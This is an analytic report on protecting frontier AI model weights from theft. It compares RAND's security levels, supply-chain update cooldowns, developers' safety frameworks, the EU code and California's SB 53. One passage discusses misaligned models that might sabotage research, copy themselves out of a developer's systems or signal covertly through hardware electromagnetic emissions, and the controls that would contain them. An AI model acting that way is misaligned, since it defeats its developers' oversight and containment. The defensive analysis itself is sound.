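Searches and rebuilds do little about existing access because an employee's permissions are still there after the security team reinstalls the machine.

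### What the table leaves open

None of the controls has a strong mark against patience or legal reach either. Several slow down a patient attacker, but each leaves the attacker something to wait for, such as an accidental connection or a promotion. Only three of the ten help against legal reach, and none of them reliably stops the developer's home government.

Every control is absent from at least one row, so no single control is enough against every kind of attacker.

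The table also omits attackers who use the model as ordinary customers. RAND cites researchers who recovered part of the internal parameters of several OpenAI models through normal paid access. Its experts disagreed about whether someone could extract a whole model this way, with views ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". RAND's SL3 benchmark limits how many requests one account can make. RAND estimates that extracting all the weights at 100 tokens per second would probably take months. An attacker with many accounts could go faster, so the developer also has to look for unusual patterns across accounts.

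### Where one control works against several attackers

Outsiders often end up using an insider's permissions. In the 2013 breach of the US retailer Target, attackers first broke into a company that serviced its heating and air conditioning, then used that company's access to Target's network to reach customer data. The breach affected 110 million customers, according to RAND. Honest staff at Target could not have prevented this, but tighter limits on the contractor's account might have.

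RAND points out that controls on insiders also hinder outsiders who pose as insiders. It advises developers at SL3 to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities, perhaps because they have studied the system longer than the people who built it.

Limits on what an account can do apply to both a dishonest employee and a hacker using an employee's password. A background check does not help against the hacker, because the employee whose password was taken may be honest. A physical security key can keep the hacker out, but it does not restrain a dishonest employee, who already has the key.

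Thiergart and colleagues expect a similar overlap between defences against states and defences against misaligned AI, meaning models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out. A slow cable and a ban on running unapproved code near the weights both limit a model as much as a human intruder. The SL5 draft also says an advanced model might communicate secretly by varying the electromagnetic signals from its hardware. The shielded racks that protect against eavesdroppers would block those signals too.

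Other controls, such as background checks, travel reports and the threat of prosecution, have no obvious equivalent for a model. The draft's rules for buildings depend on whether the developer is worried only about theft or also about sabotage and autonomous AI. The draft reports no tests of how well defences against states would contain a misaligned model.

### Installing updates quickly or waiting

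Installing updates quickly closes known flaws before attackers can use them. RAND notes that attackers have exploited flaws in some remote-access products within days of a patch. Its SL3 benchmark allows two days to install critical updates on staff devices and a week on production systems.

But an attacker can also hide malicious code in an update. In September 2025, an attacker tricked one programmer into revealing a password for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and then published malicious versions of chalk, debug and around a dozen other packages. Together, these packages had more than 2 billion downloads a week. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, the malicious versions were available for about two hours. Automatic update tools can install a new version well within that time.

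On March 31, 2026, an attacker used a compromised npm account to publish malicious versions of axios, another popular package. These versions installed a program that let the attacker control the machine remotely.

One defence is a waiting period, often called a cooldown, during which update tools ignore a new release. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), the JavaScript tools pnpm and Yarn added an optional waiting period in September 2025, Bun followed in October, and npm's own installer did so in February 2026. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates automatically, had offered one since July 2025. On July 14, 2026, GitHub announced in *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) that Dependabot would wait three days by default.

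Before that change, few projects used the option. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. Between July 2025 and April 2026, 135 of them (about 9 percent) adopted a waiting period. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases where the researchers could identify one. The most common delay was seven days.

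The evidence for waiting comes mainly from past attacks. *package managers need to cool down* cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, eight of which had a window of less than a week. GitHub cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026, in which the malicious versions of axios and several other products disappeared within hours. Both samples include only attacks that someone noticed, so they probably overstate how often a short wait would help.

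A three-day wait would have stopped none of the five planted-code cases in the earlier table of detection times, because even the shortest, the PyTorch attack, lasted five days. GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by a package's own maintainer, or a compromised build system. A waiting period is therefore most useful against criminals who want quick results and much less useful against a patient state.

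### How the tools handle urgent fixes

Dependabot reduces the conflict by delaying ordinary new versions but letting updates that fix a known security flaw go through immediately. It also overrides the waiting periods in pnpm and Yarn for these fixes, since those settings could otherwise block them.

Hex, the package manager for the Elixir programming language, lifts the waiting period if the version already in use has a security warning or its maintainers have withdrawn it. This makes sense because waiting is riskiest when the installed version is known to be dangerous.

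Sonatype, which sells software supply chain security, objects in *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* that a waiting period can't distinguish an urgent fix from a malicious release. Exempting urgent fixes helps only if someone has published a warning about the flaw. If a maintainer fixes a flaw quietly, users may still wait three days for the fix. The exemption would also let an attacker skip the wait by inserting malicious code into an announced fix.

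*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* raises a different objection, that people who wait depend on others to install the software first and get hacked. If everyone waited, fewer victims would raise the alarm. The objection is weaker for attacks that researchers and automated scanners can find by examining the new release, without anyone having to install it. It is stronger for code that looks harmless until it runs on a real target.

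A developer protecting weights can wait longer to install updates on some machines than on others. A server that anyone on the internet can reach needs fixes for known flaws almost immediately. An isolated machine that holds the weights is harder to attack through those flaws, so the security team has more time to examine an update before installing it. Using fewer outside packages reduces both the risk of unfixed flaws and the risk of harmful updates.

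### Security software with too much power

Security programs that watch every machine need broad permissions. They read files, monitor other programs and often carry out commands from a central console. An attacker who takes over the console may be able to use all these permissions.

In 2022, an intruder tricked an Uber employee to get past the company's login checks, then reached its portal for SentinelOne, a commercial security product. RAND reports that the intruder used this access to run code on more machines and stay in the network.

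Security software can also cause damage without an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A malicious update with the same reach could have copied files instead.

RAND's benchmarks conflict over third-party security software. SL1 includes commercial security software on the organisation's devices, and each higher level keeps the controls below it. But SL3 bars third-party services from accessing the weights. A security program with administrator rights on a machine that handles unencrypted weights could probably read them, and its maker could send it new instructions.

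A developer can satisfy both requirements by running the console itself, inside the isolated network, so that the maker has no connection to it. Two people should approve any command the console sends to a machine with the weights, and the security team should test updates before installing them. Alternatively, the developer could monitor network traffic from a separate device. An attacker who took over that device would have less power over the servers, but the defenders would also see less of what happens inside them.

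### Keeping the weights in one place

RAND considers it critical to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on this. For example, a security team can't limit access to a copy it doesn't know about. Using fewer sites also reduces the number of guards to hire and buildings to inspect.

However, keeping the weights at a single site puts them under one government and exposes them to a single physical attack. On the day of Myanmar's 2021 coup, the army sent soldiers to break into data centres across the country. When employees resisted, the soldiers held them at gunpoint, according to RAND. Passwords and network controls offer little protection against armed soldiers, and two-person rules offer no more if the soldiers can threaten both people.

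The best number of sites depends on whether the developer is more worried about theft or loss. Suppose each site has a 1 percent chance per year of a theft and a separate 1 percent chance of losing its copy through seizure, fire or sabotage. If the sites are independent, the risks are as follows.

| Sites with a usable copy | Chance of at least one theft | Chance of losing every copy |
|---|---|---|
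| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.00000001% |

Each new site adds nearly one percentage point to the risk of theft, but sites beyond the second barely reduce the risk of loss. A developer could do better by keeping one usable copy, plus an encrypted backup in a second country with the key stored elsewhere. The backup would protect against loss without giving the second country's government a model it can run.

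### Variety and simplicity

The SL5 draft requires long-distance links to pair encryption devices from different makers. NIST, whose guidance the draft includes, warns that variety can add complexity and lead to mistakes. The security team has to learn two products, install two sets of updates and track flaws in both.

A link that runs through two devices also fails more often than a link with one. If each device works 99.9 percent of the time and stops all traffic when it fails, a link with one is down for about 9 hours a year, and a link with two for about 17.5 hours. Thiergart and colleagues list backup arrangements for such devices as an open question. Spare devices would reduce the downtime, but each is another device to buy, inspect and protect.

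Variety is probably worthwhile at a few important points, such as the links between sites. Using two operating systems on every laptop would be harder to justify, since an attacker might need to break only the weaker one.

### Why strength in one place does not make up for weakness in another

RAND points out that different kinds of attack can be independent paths to the weights, so more spending on software security doesn't compensate for an unguarded door or an employee who takes bribes.

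In a 2023 case that RAND cites, AI researchers at Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through an access token with too many permissions. The data included passwords, keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. An outsider could have read it without getting past any of Microsoft's stronger defences.

To see the effect of one weak route, suppose a developer has six independent routes to its weights. An attacker who tries all six has a 2 percent chance of success on each of five and a 30 percent chance on the sixth. The attacker fails only if all six attempts fail, so the chance of theft is 1 − 0.98⁵ × 0.70, or about 37 percent.

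| Change | Chance of theft |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Halve the risk on the five small routes | 33% |
| Close the five small routes completely | 30% |
| Halve the risk on the large route | 23% |
| Close the large route completely | 10% |

Halving the risk on the large route lowers the total risk by about 13.6 percentage points, which is more than closing all five small routes would. Halving the risk on the five small routes lowers the total by 3.3 points, so halving the large risk would be the better investment even if it cost four times as much.

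This calculation assumes the attacker tries every route. An attacker who can try only one would choose the 30 percent route, and improvements to the others would make no difference.

### When routes depend on each other

An attacker has to complete every step in a chain to steal the weights. Suppose an attacker has an 80 percent chance of getting a foothold, a 20 percent chance of then reaching the weights, and a 10 percent chance of then getting them out. The chance of theft is 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.10, or 1.6 percent. Halving any one of these probabilities halves the chance of theft. A strong control at one step can therefore make up for a weak one at another, so the developer should strengthen whichever control costs least to improve.

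Most real systems combine both patterns. Several routes may lead to the weights but share the same final step. If the six routes above only let the attacker read the weights, and the attacker then has a 50 percent chance of sending them out through a shared connection, the total risk is about 18 percent. An output limit that lowers the 50 percent chance to 25 percent cuts the total risk to about 9 percent. The limit protects against all six routes, provided none lets the attacker walk out with a disk.

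An attacker who succeeds by one route may be more likely to succeed by another. RAND's experts described staff with "break glass" access, which lets them reach sensitive data or every encryption key in an emergency or for legal reasons. Some of these staff work in departments with little technical knowledge. An attacker who takes over one of their accounts could get past several defences at once.

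Such links between separate routes change the total chance of theft only moderately. If the five small routes work only when the large one does, the chance falls from 37 to 30 percent. If no two routes work at the same time, it rises to 40 percent. In both cases, halving the large risk helps far more than halving the small ones.

Dependence between steps matters much more for a chain, where the attacker must get through every step. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance at each of three independent steps, the chance of getting through all three is 12.5 percent. If one stolen account opens all three, the chance is 50 percent, and a fourth step that the same account opens would not reduce it.

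The largest risk depends on whether the attacker is a junior engineer, a criminal group or a state agency, so a developer has to calculate the risks separately for each.

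## Which attackers do developers and regulators say current security covers?

Most large AI developers that name kinds of attacker claim protection against criminals and other outsiders without state backing. None of the six frameworks compared below claims that the developer can already stop a capable state that specifically targets it. The frameworks differ most on insiders. The European Union (EU) and California both require developers to describe their security, but let them choose many of the attackers that security should cover.

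### How six developers name their attackers

A frontier safety framework sets out how a developer will manage severe risks from its models, including theft of the weights. Most frameworks call for stronger security as models become more dangerous.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses RAND's security levels. It recommends security in line with SL2 for models that could substantially help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could replace whole research teams. The company adopts RAND's account of which attackers each level should stop, but not its list of measures, so readers can't use RAND's benchmarks to check Google's work. Because RAND's SL2 leaves out insiders, Google could meet its recommendation for a model that could help people make weapons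 of mass destruction without being able to stop a dishonest researcher.

In its Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025), Microsoft promises to protect high-risk models against most cybercrime groups and insider threats. xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025) describes security sufficient to stop theft by a motivated non-state actor. That phrase excludes states, and it is unclear whether it includes xAI's own staff.

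OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) lists security controls, such as least privilege and layered defences, but doesn't specify which attackers they have to stop. Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) restricts the company's most dangerous models to a small number of experts and commits the company to protecting against hacking and theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable.

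Anthropic publishes a list of attackers. The table below applies each text to the three example attackers from the first section. The last three columns are interpretations, because no company has commented on these examples.

| Developer and date of text | How it names attackers | Junior engineer | Criminal group | State agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | List of actors | Not covered | Covered, with a few exceptions | Not covered |
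| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | RAND's levels | From SL3 | From SL3 | From SL4, except its legal powers |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Short list | Covered for high-risk models | Most such groups | Not claimed |
| xAI (August 2025) | One phrase | Unclear | Covered | Not covered |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Not named | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meta (February 2025) | Not named | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

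The dates matter because developers can rewrite these documents at any time. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A detailed list of attackers also doesn't mean better security, because Microsoft may fail to stop some of the attackers on its list and OpenAI may well stop attackers it doesn't name.

### The attackers in Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are separate from RAND's security levels despite the similar names. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to make the company highly protected against most attempts to steal model weights. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on May 14, 2025, divides attackers into two groups:

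- In scope are hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.
- Out of scope are state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can develop new attacks using zero-days.

Anthropic excluded these attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. For example, a state that already has weapons scientists would gain little from a model that mainly helps beginners.

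The standard's phrase "internal employees" includes only basic insiders, whom a footnote defines as people with no permanent or temporary access to the systems that process model weights. The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, who have permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access.

"Sophisticated" therefore refers to access rather than skill. The junior engineer, who works with the weights every day but has little hacking skill, is a sophisticated insider and out of scope. An expert hacker in the sales department would be a basic insider and in scope, unless a state had recruited that person.

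The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone compromised by a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Eight days later, on May 22, it first activated the ASL-3 standard, for its model Claude Opus 4.

In the policy's changelog, Anthropic explains the change in terms of the two dangers that ASL-3 was meant to address. The first was that people with basic scientific training might use a model to make weapons. Anthropic thought large numbers of such people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak, a prompting technique that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights, so employees added little to the risk. The second danger was sabotage by an AI system that does research inside the company. Such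 sabotage doesn't generally depend on theft.

The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable, but the argument about numbers is weaker, because having few possible thieves makes theft less likely but no less harmful. A single employee who published the weights would give everyone a copy without safeguards, and the developer could not withdraw that copy the way it can fix a jailbreak.

Despite the exclusion, the company did have controls on these employees. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which anyone who needs the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission then expires automatically. This system was one of more than 100 new controls, but Anthropic did not claim that they were enough to stop an employee with access.

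The boundary is also hard to maintain because criminals often work through employees' accounts. A criminal group that takes over a researcher's laptop is in scope, but it has the permissions of someone who is out of scope. If security keys and device checks fail to keep the group out, the remaining defences have to stop someone with the researcher's access, and the amendment removed the commitment to do that.

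### The dispute over cloud providers

Anthropic sells access to Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights run in those companies' data centres. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, argued that Anthropic was therefore breaking its own policy. His argument had four steps:

1. The ASL-3 standard covers corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at Anthropic's business partners.
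2. The weights run on servers that the three cloud companies own and operate.
3. A team with a senior executive's support could get almost unlimited physical access to those servers, for example by altering the access records.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights from a running machine.

Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely. He estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year. He also did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless, and cared mainly about whether its written commitments meant anything.

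Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partners. He later said the May amendment answered Habryka's concern.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said this threat was out of scope because the amendment excluded sophisticated insiders. He considers anyone with authorised access an insider, whoever employs them. He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable.

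These replies are compatible because Anthropic can require the same controls everywhere without claiming that they would stop a partner's own executives. Its activation report requires partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insider threats and approval for access, but it does not address theft by the people in charge of those controls.

Another participant in the discussion disputed the claim that physical access was enough. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that none of its staff can read customers' data. The security company NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. This is good evidence that the servers are protected against a dishonest administrator, but weaker evidence that they are protected against a team that can open the machine and attach equipment. The cheap attacks on memory encryption described earlier required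 that kind of access, although the researchers tested Intel and AMD processors rather than Nitro.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about the word "insider". The policy's text allows at least three readings.

| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | Anthropic researcher with access to the weights | Data centre technician with no permission to see the weights | Cloud executive with no permission to see the weights |
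|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who can get access to systems that process the weights | Out of scope | Out of scope | Probably out of scope |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights | Out of scope | In scope | In scope |
| Only Anthropic's own staff with such access | Out of scope | In scope | In scope |

The footnote's wording matches the first row. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of authorised access, as in the second row, and did not know why the footnote was worded differently. Habryka pointed out that an executive without that authorisation would then be back in scope. Habryka himself read the footnote as in the third row, and the phrase "internal employees" supports that reading.

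So Anthropic's own representative did not intend the reading that best protects the company from the charge. On the other two readings, the charge depends on whether the defences would stop such a team. Karnofsky guessed that people without authorised access would find it difficult to take the weights, but he wasn't confident.

The readings cover very different numbers of people. Habryka estimated that the broadest covers 2,000 to 3,000, while people he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky disagreed and thought Anthropic would have more insiders than its partner companies. If each person has a 0.1 percent chance of being compromised in a year, as in the earlier worked example, the chance that at least one is compromised that year is 5 to 10 percent for 50 to 100 people and 86 to 95 percent for 2,000 to 3,000. Most technicians could not take the weights alone, so the larger figures overstate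 the risk of theft.

The two sides in the argument about wording defined attackers by different attributes. "Corporate espionage team" describes an attacker's employer and purpose, and suggests a certain level of skill and money, while "insider" describes existing access. A team inside a cloud company has skill and money, can already enter the building, and can physically reach the servers, so it belongs to one group that the policy covered and, on some readings, to another that it excluded. The policy had no rule for attackers who fit both. RAND's scale has a related problem because it puts insiders and criminal groups in one category.

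### What Anthropic has claimed since version 3

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, lists both side by side for each dangerous capability.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan for security | Its recommendation for the industry |
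|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of misuse | Roughly RAND's SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Ambitious research projects on security, and central logs that AI checks for threats | Roughly SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

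Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore doesn't promise to follow its own industry recommendations if other developers don't. The drawback is that readers can no longer infer from a model's capabilities how well Anthropic has promised to protect it.

The list of attackers also depends on politics, because the recommendations call for developers to defend against the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Companies or countries under the same regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. This could save money, but it would leave a developer exposed if another member cheated.

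The policy no longer lists the attackers that ASL-3 covers. Anthropic now lists them in the risk reports it has to publish every three to six months. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic claims strong protection against most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. The claim still excludes state programmes that target the company, the ten or so strongest non-state groups, and sophisticated insiders. The report repeats the old definition of a sophisticated insider, which leaves it unclear whether cloud staff count.

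Anthropic's reason for the exclusions has changed, however. In 2025 it argued that protection against the excluded outsiders was unnecessary because they would gain little from the model. That argument becomes harder to make as models become useful to experts as well as beginners. In the February report, the company says that stopping sophisticated insiders and the most capable states would require "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

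A second risk report followed in August. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, the scope stayed the same, and Anthropic said that no frontier developer, including itself, could currently stop the excluded attackers. The company expected the task to get harder because it keeps adding computers from providers with uneven security, attackers' tools are improving faster than defences, and theft becomes more attractive as developers block other ways of getting an unguarded model.

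The August report lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by a second person and hourly logins for privileged accounts. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which six. The redactions are understandable, since publishing a weakness could help a thief, but they leave outsiders unable to tell whether, for example, the two-person rule has exceptions that would let the junior engineer avoid it.

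The same report describes an April 2026 incident involving less privileged access. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, a powerful model that was not on general sale. The key gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. The contractors did not reach any weights. If contractors count as insiders, these were basic insiders, whom ASL-3 is supposed to cover.

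Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes work that began the same month, after the company decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It considered its Mythos model capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work. These changes should help against both hackers and insiders with access, but Anthropic did not say how many accounts lost access. It also did not extend its security claims to the well-resourced attackers it now expects.

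### The security goal in the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide an adequate level of cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign but is still subject to the Act.

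The code requires each signatory to define a security goal that names the attackers its measures should stop. These must include outsiders without state backing, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects, given what its models can do now and may soon be able to do. Developers don't always have to include states, but a developer that has said publicly that it expects to attract well-resourced attackers would find it hard to leave states out.

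The code lists separate measures against insider threats in an appendix. Developers must run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights, and must train staff to recognise and report insider threats. They must also run models in isolated environments and check training data for signs of tampering, because the code's definition of insider threats includes models that copy themselves out of the developer's systems or commit sabotage.

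Under this wording, whether someone needs a background check depends on whether they could access the weights, not whether they are allowed to. This seems to include a data-centre contractor who could get at the weights without authorisation. The wording does not expressly include a cloud company's executives, so the dispute over Anthropic's policy could arise again under the code.

Other measures include keeping a register of every device and location that holds the weights. Developers may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would gain little from it.

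The code's main weakness is that each developer sets its own goal. A developer could mention insiders, as the code requires, but exclude everyone with access to the weights, who are the most dangerous insiders. Whether the European Commission would accept such a goal is unclear. The Commission's AI Office receives the full frameworks, but signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

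### California's law and the White House accord

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". The framework must therefore cover insiders, but the law sets no minimum level of security and does not require developers to name the attackers they can stop.

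The law affects security claims mainly by banning materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its published framework. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, though the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. California's attorney general could therefore take up a dispute like the one over cloud providers. In Anthropic's case, the outcome would depend mostly on the wording of the documents it uses to address the law's requirements, which are separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Developers that name no attackers run less risk of making a false claim, so the law may discourage them from being specific.

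SB 53 requires developers to report unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A spy agency could therefore copy a model and use it quietly for years without triggering a report under that part of the law. The EU code is stricter. It requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days of becoming aware of it, whether or not anyone is hurt.

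The federal government has so far relied on voluntary promises. Six companies, not including Microsoft, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The administration calls all AI "super intelligence". Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

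Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor who examines weight security before then would have to rely on what each company says it protects against. Auditors could do this at Anthropic, which lists the attackers it aims to stop, and at Google, which uses RAND's levels. At OpenAI and Meta, they would first have to ask which attackers the company's security is meant to stop.

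### What independent ratings measure

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates developers' frameworks against risk management methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its assessment uses 65 criteria, grouped under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company. Security is one part of treating risks. In 2025, twelve companies scored between 8 and 35 percent. SaferAI calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52 percent.

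For the December 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, eight experts graded eight companies using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The 35 indicators cover written frameworks and other areas, including current harms, safety research and information sharing.

| Developer | SaferAI's score (2025) | Future of Life Institute's grade (December 2025) |
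|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 22% | D |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 18% | D |

The results are weak evidence of which attackers a developer can stop. SaferAI scored Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind, although Google ties its security to RAND's categories of attacker and Meta names no attackers. OpenAI, which also names none, came second in both assessments. Both assessments predate version 3 of Anthropic's policy, and neither involved trying to break into a company.

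Developers do commission tests of their own. Anthropic's activation report mentions simulated attacks by outside experts and outside audits that led the company to improve the design of its ASL-3 controls. Such tests can provide much better evidence than policy documents, but the company publishes few of the results. Version 3.4 of its policy also provides for a yearly outside review of whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not of whether the procedures worked. The policy requires a full external review of any risk report that has significant redactions and covers a model that meets the threshold for automated AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy, can also request a review of all or part of any risk report, but that review may stay private.

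### Delaying training to improve security

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while smaller research projects continued. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

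Under version 2.2 of the policy, if a new model in training matched or exceeded the capabilities of one that required the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic would pause training until the standard was in place. Under version 3.4, Anthropic's firm commitments to delay depend mainly on what competitors are doing, though it can still choose to pause at other times.

Six weeks is enough to remove unnecessary permissions, replace keys and search for hidden intruders, which would help against criminals and some insiders. It is too short for the measures described as necessary against the strongest states in the SL5 draft, such as new buildings and redesigned chips. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but the security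 team would gain much more time than that to work on defences before the new model's weights exist.

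## Can a single security level certify protection against every kind of attacker?

An auditor can correctly certify a developer at SL3 only if the developer's controls would stop every attacker in the SL3 category, including any who work together.

### Why attackers do not fall into one order

Neither RAND nor any certification standard makes the following argument. It is original reasoning, and its scores are illustrative.

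Each attacker gets a score from 1 (low) to 4 (high) on each of the six attributes. The junior engineer scores 1 for skill and 4 for access, while the criminal group scores 4 for skill and 1 for access, so neither equals or exceeds the other on all six.

A single scale can't express this, because it has to rank one attacker above the other or give them the same number. Adding the scores gives each a total of 5. But an attacker who scores 2 for skill and 3 for access also gets 5, and may have neither the expertise to break good software nor enough permissions to avoid it.

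The coverage of a set of controls is the set of attacker profiles it stops. Suppose only two of the six attributes matter, access and skill, and a thief has to get past two controls. The first is an isolated network, which keeps out anyone with an access score below 3. The second is an interface inside that network that returns a model's answers but not its weights, which stops anyone with a skill score below 3.

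| Attacker | Skill | Access | Can reach the interface | Can break the interface | Steals the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior engineer | 1 | 4 | Yes | No | No |
| Criminal group | 4 | 1 | No | Yes | No |
| Group that has recruited the engineer | 4 | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two controls stop 12 of the 16 combinations of skill and access, including the engineer and the group when each acts alone. They fail when the group writes a program to break the interface and the engineer runs it. The group could realistically recruit the engineer, since RAND's experts gave OC3 attackers a high score for bribery.

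### When one level is enough

The combined profile of several attackers is the highest score among them on each attribute. For the engineer and the group, that is 4 for skill and 4 for access. If controls that stop one attacker also stop any weaker one, and cooperating attackers can fully pool their strengths, then the condition for a sound level follows in four steps.

1. A level promises to stop every attacker in a category.
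2. If those attackers can cooperate, the level also has to stop every team they could form.
3. No team scores higher on any attribute than the combined profile of the whole category, so controls that stop the combined profile stop every member and every team.
4. If the controls do not stop the combined profile, the members with the highest scores can form a team that succeeds.

A single level is therefore sound only if its controls hold against the combined profile. Testing the controls against each member of the category separately is enough only if one member is at least as strong as all the others on every attribute. For example, in a category of lone hackers who differ only in skill, the combined profile is that of the most skilled hacker.

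OC3 does not meet this condition, since it contains both the engineer and the group. The SL3 benchmark includes the measures needed against each, but those measures may not stop the two working together. RAND defines OC4 to include all the capacities of OC3, so a system that truly met SL4 would stop the group and its recruited engineer. A developer worried about that team has to test its SL3 controls against it or aim for SL4.

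The combined profile is only an approximation. It can overstate a team's strength, because a criminal group that needs income within months doesn't become patient by recruiting someone who can wait. It can also understate a team's strength, because two junior engineers have the same highest scores as one but together can defeat a two-person rule. An assessor therefore has to state how many insiders the controls can withstand, as well as how strong each attacker is.

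A certificate covering every kind of attacker would have to include states with the best hackers and legal power over the developer. The combined attacker profile would score 4 on all six attributes. No available set of controls reliably stops such an attacker, so a certificate issued today can be accurate only if it covers a narrower category of attackers.

### Reporting the lowest rating

Certification schemes in other industries also have to turn many ratings into a result that customers can use, and three of them do this in different ways. We can compare them by applying each to a hypothetical developer whose software can withstand expert hackers but whose several hundred researchers can each copy the weights without anyone else's help.

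FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, products that encrypt data and protect keys. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* describes four security levels in each of 11 areas. Independent accredited laboratories test each module, and US and Canadian authorities review the results.

A module's overall level is the lowest it reaches in any area. An encryption device that reaches Level 4 in ten areas but only Level 2 in physical security is therefore Level 2 overall. Thiergart and colleagues require at least Level 3 for the encryption devices between SL5 sites, so this device would not qualify.

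The rule can also limit a whole type of product. NIST's *Revised Draft FIPS 140-3* (2009), which NIST later retired, capped software modules at an overall Level 2 because some areas offered no Level 3 for software.

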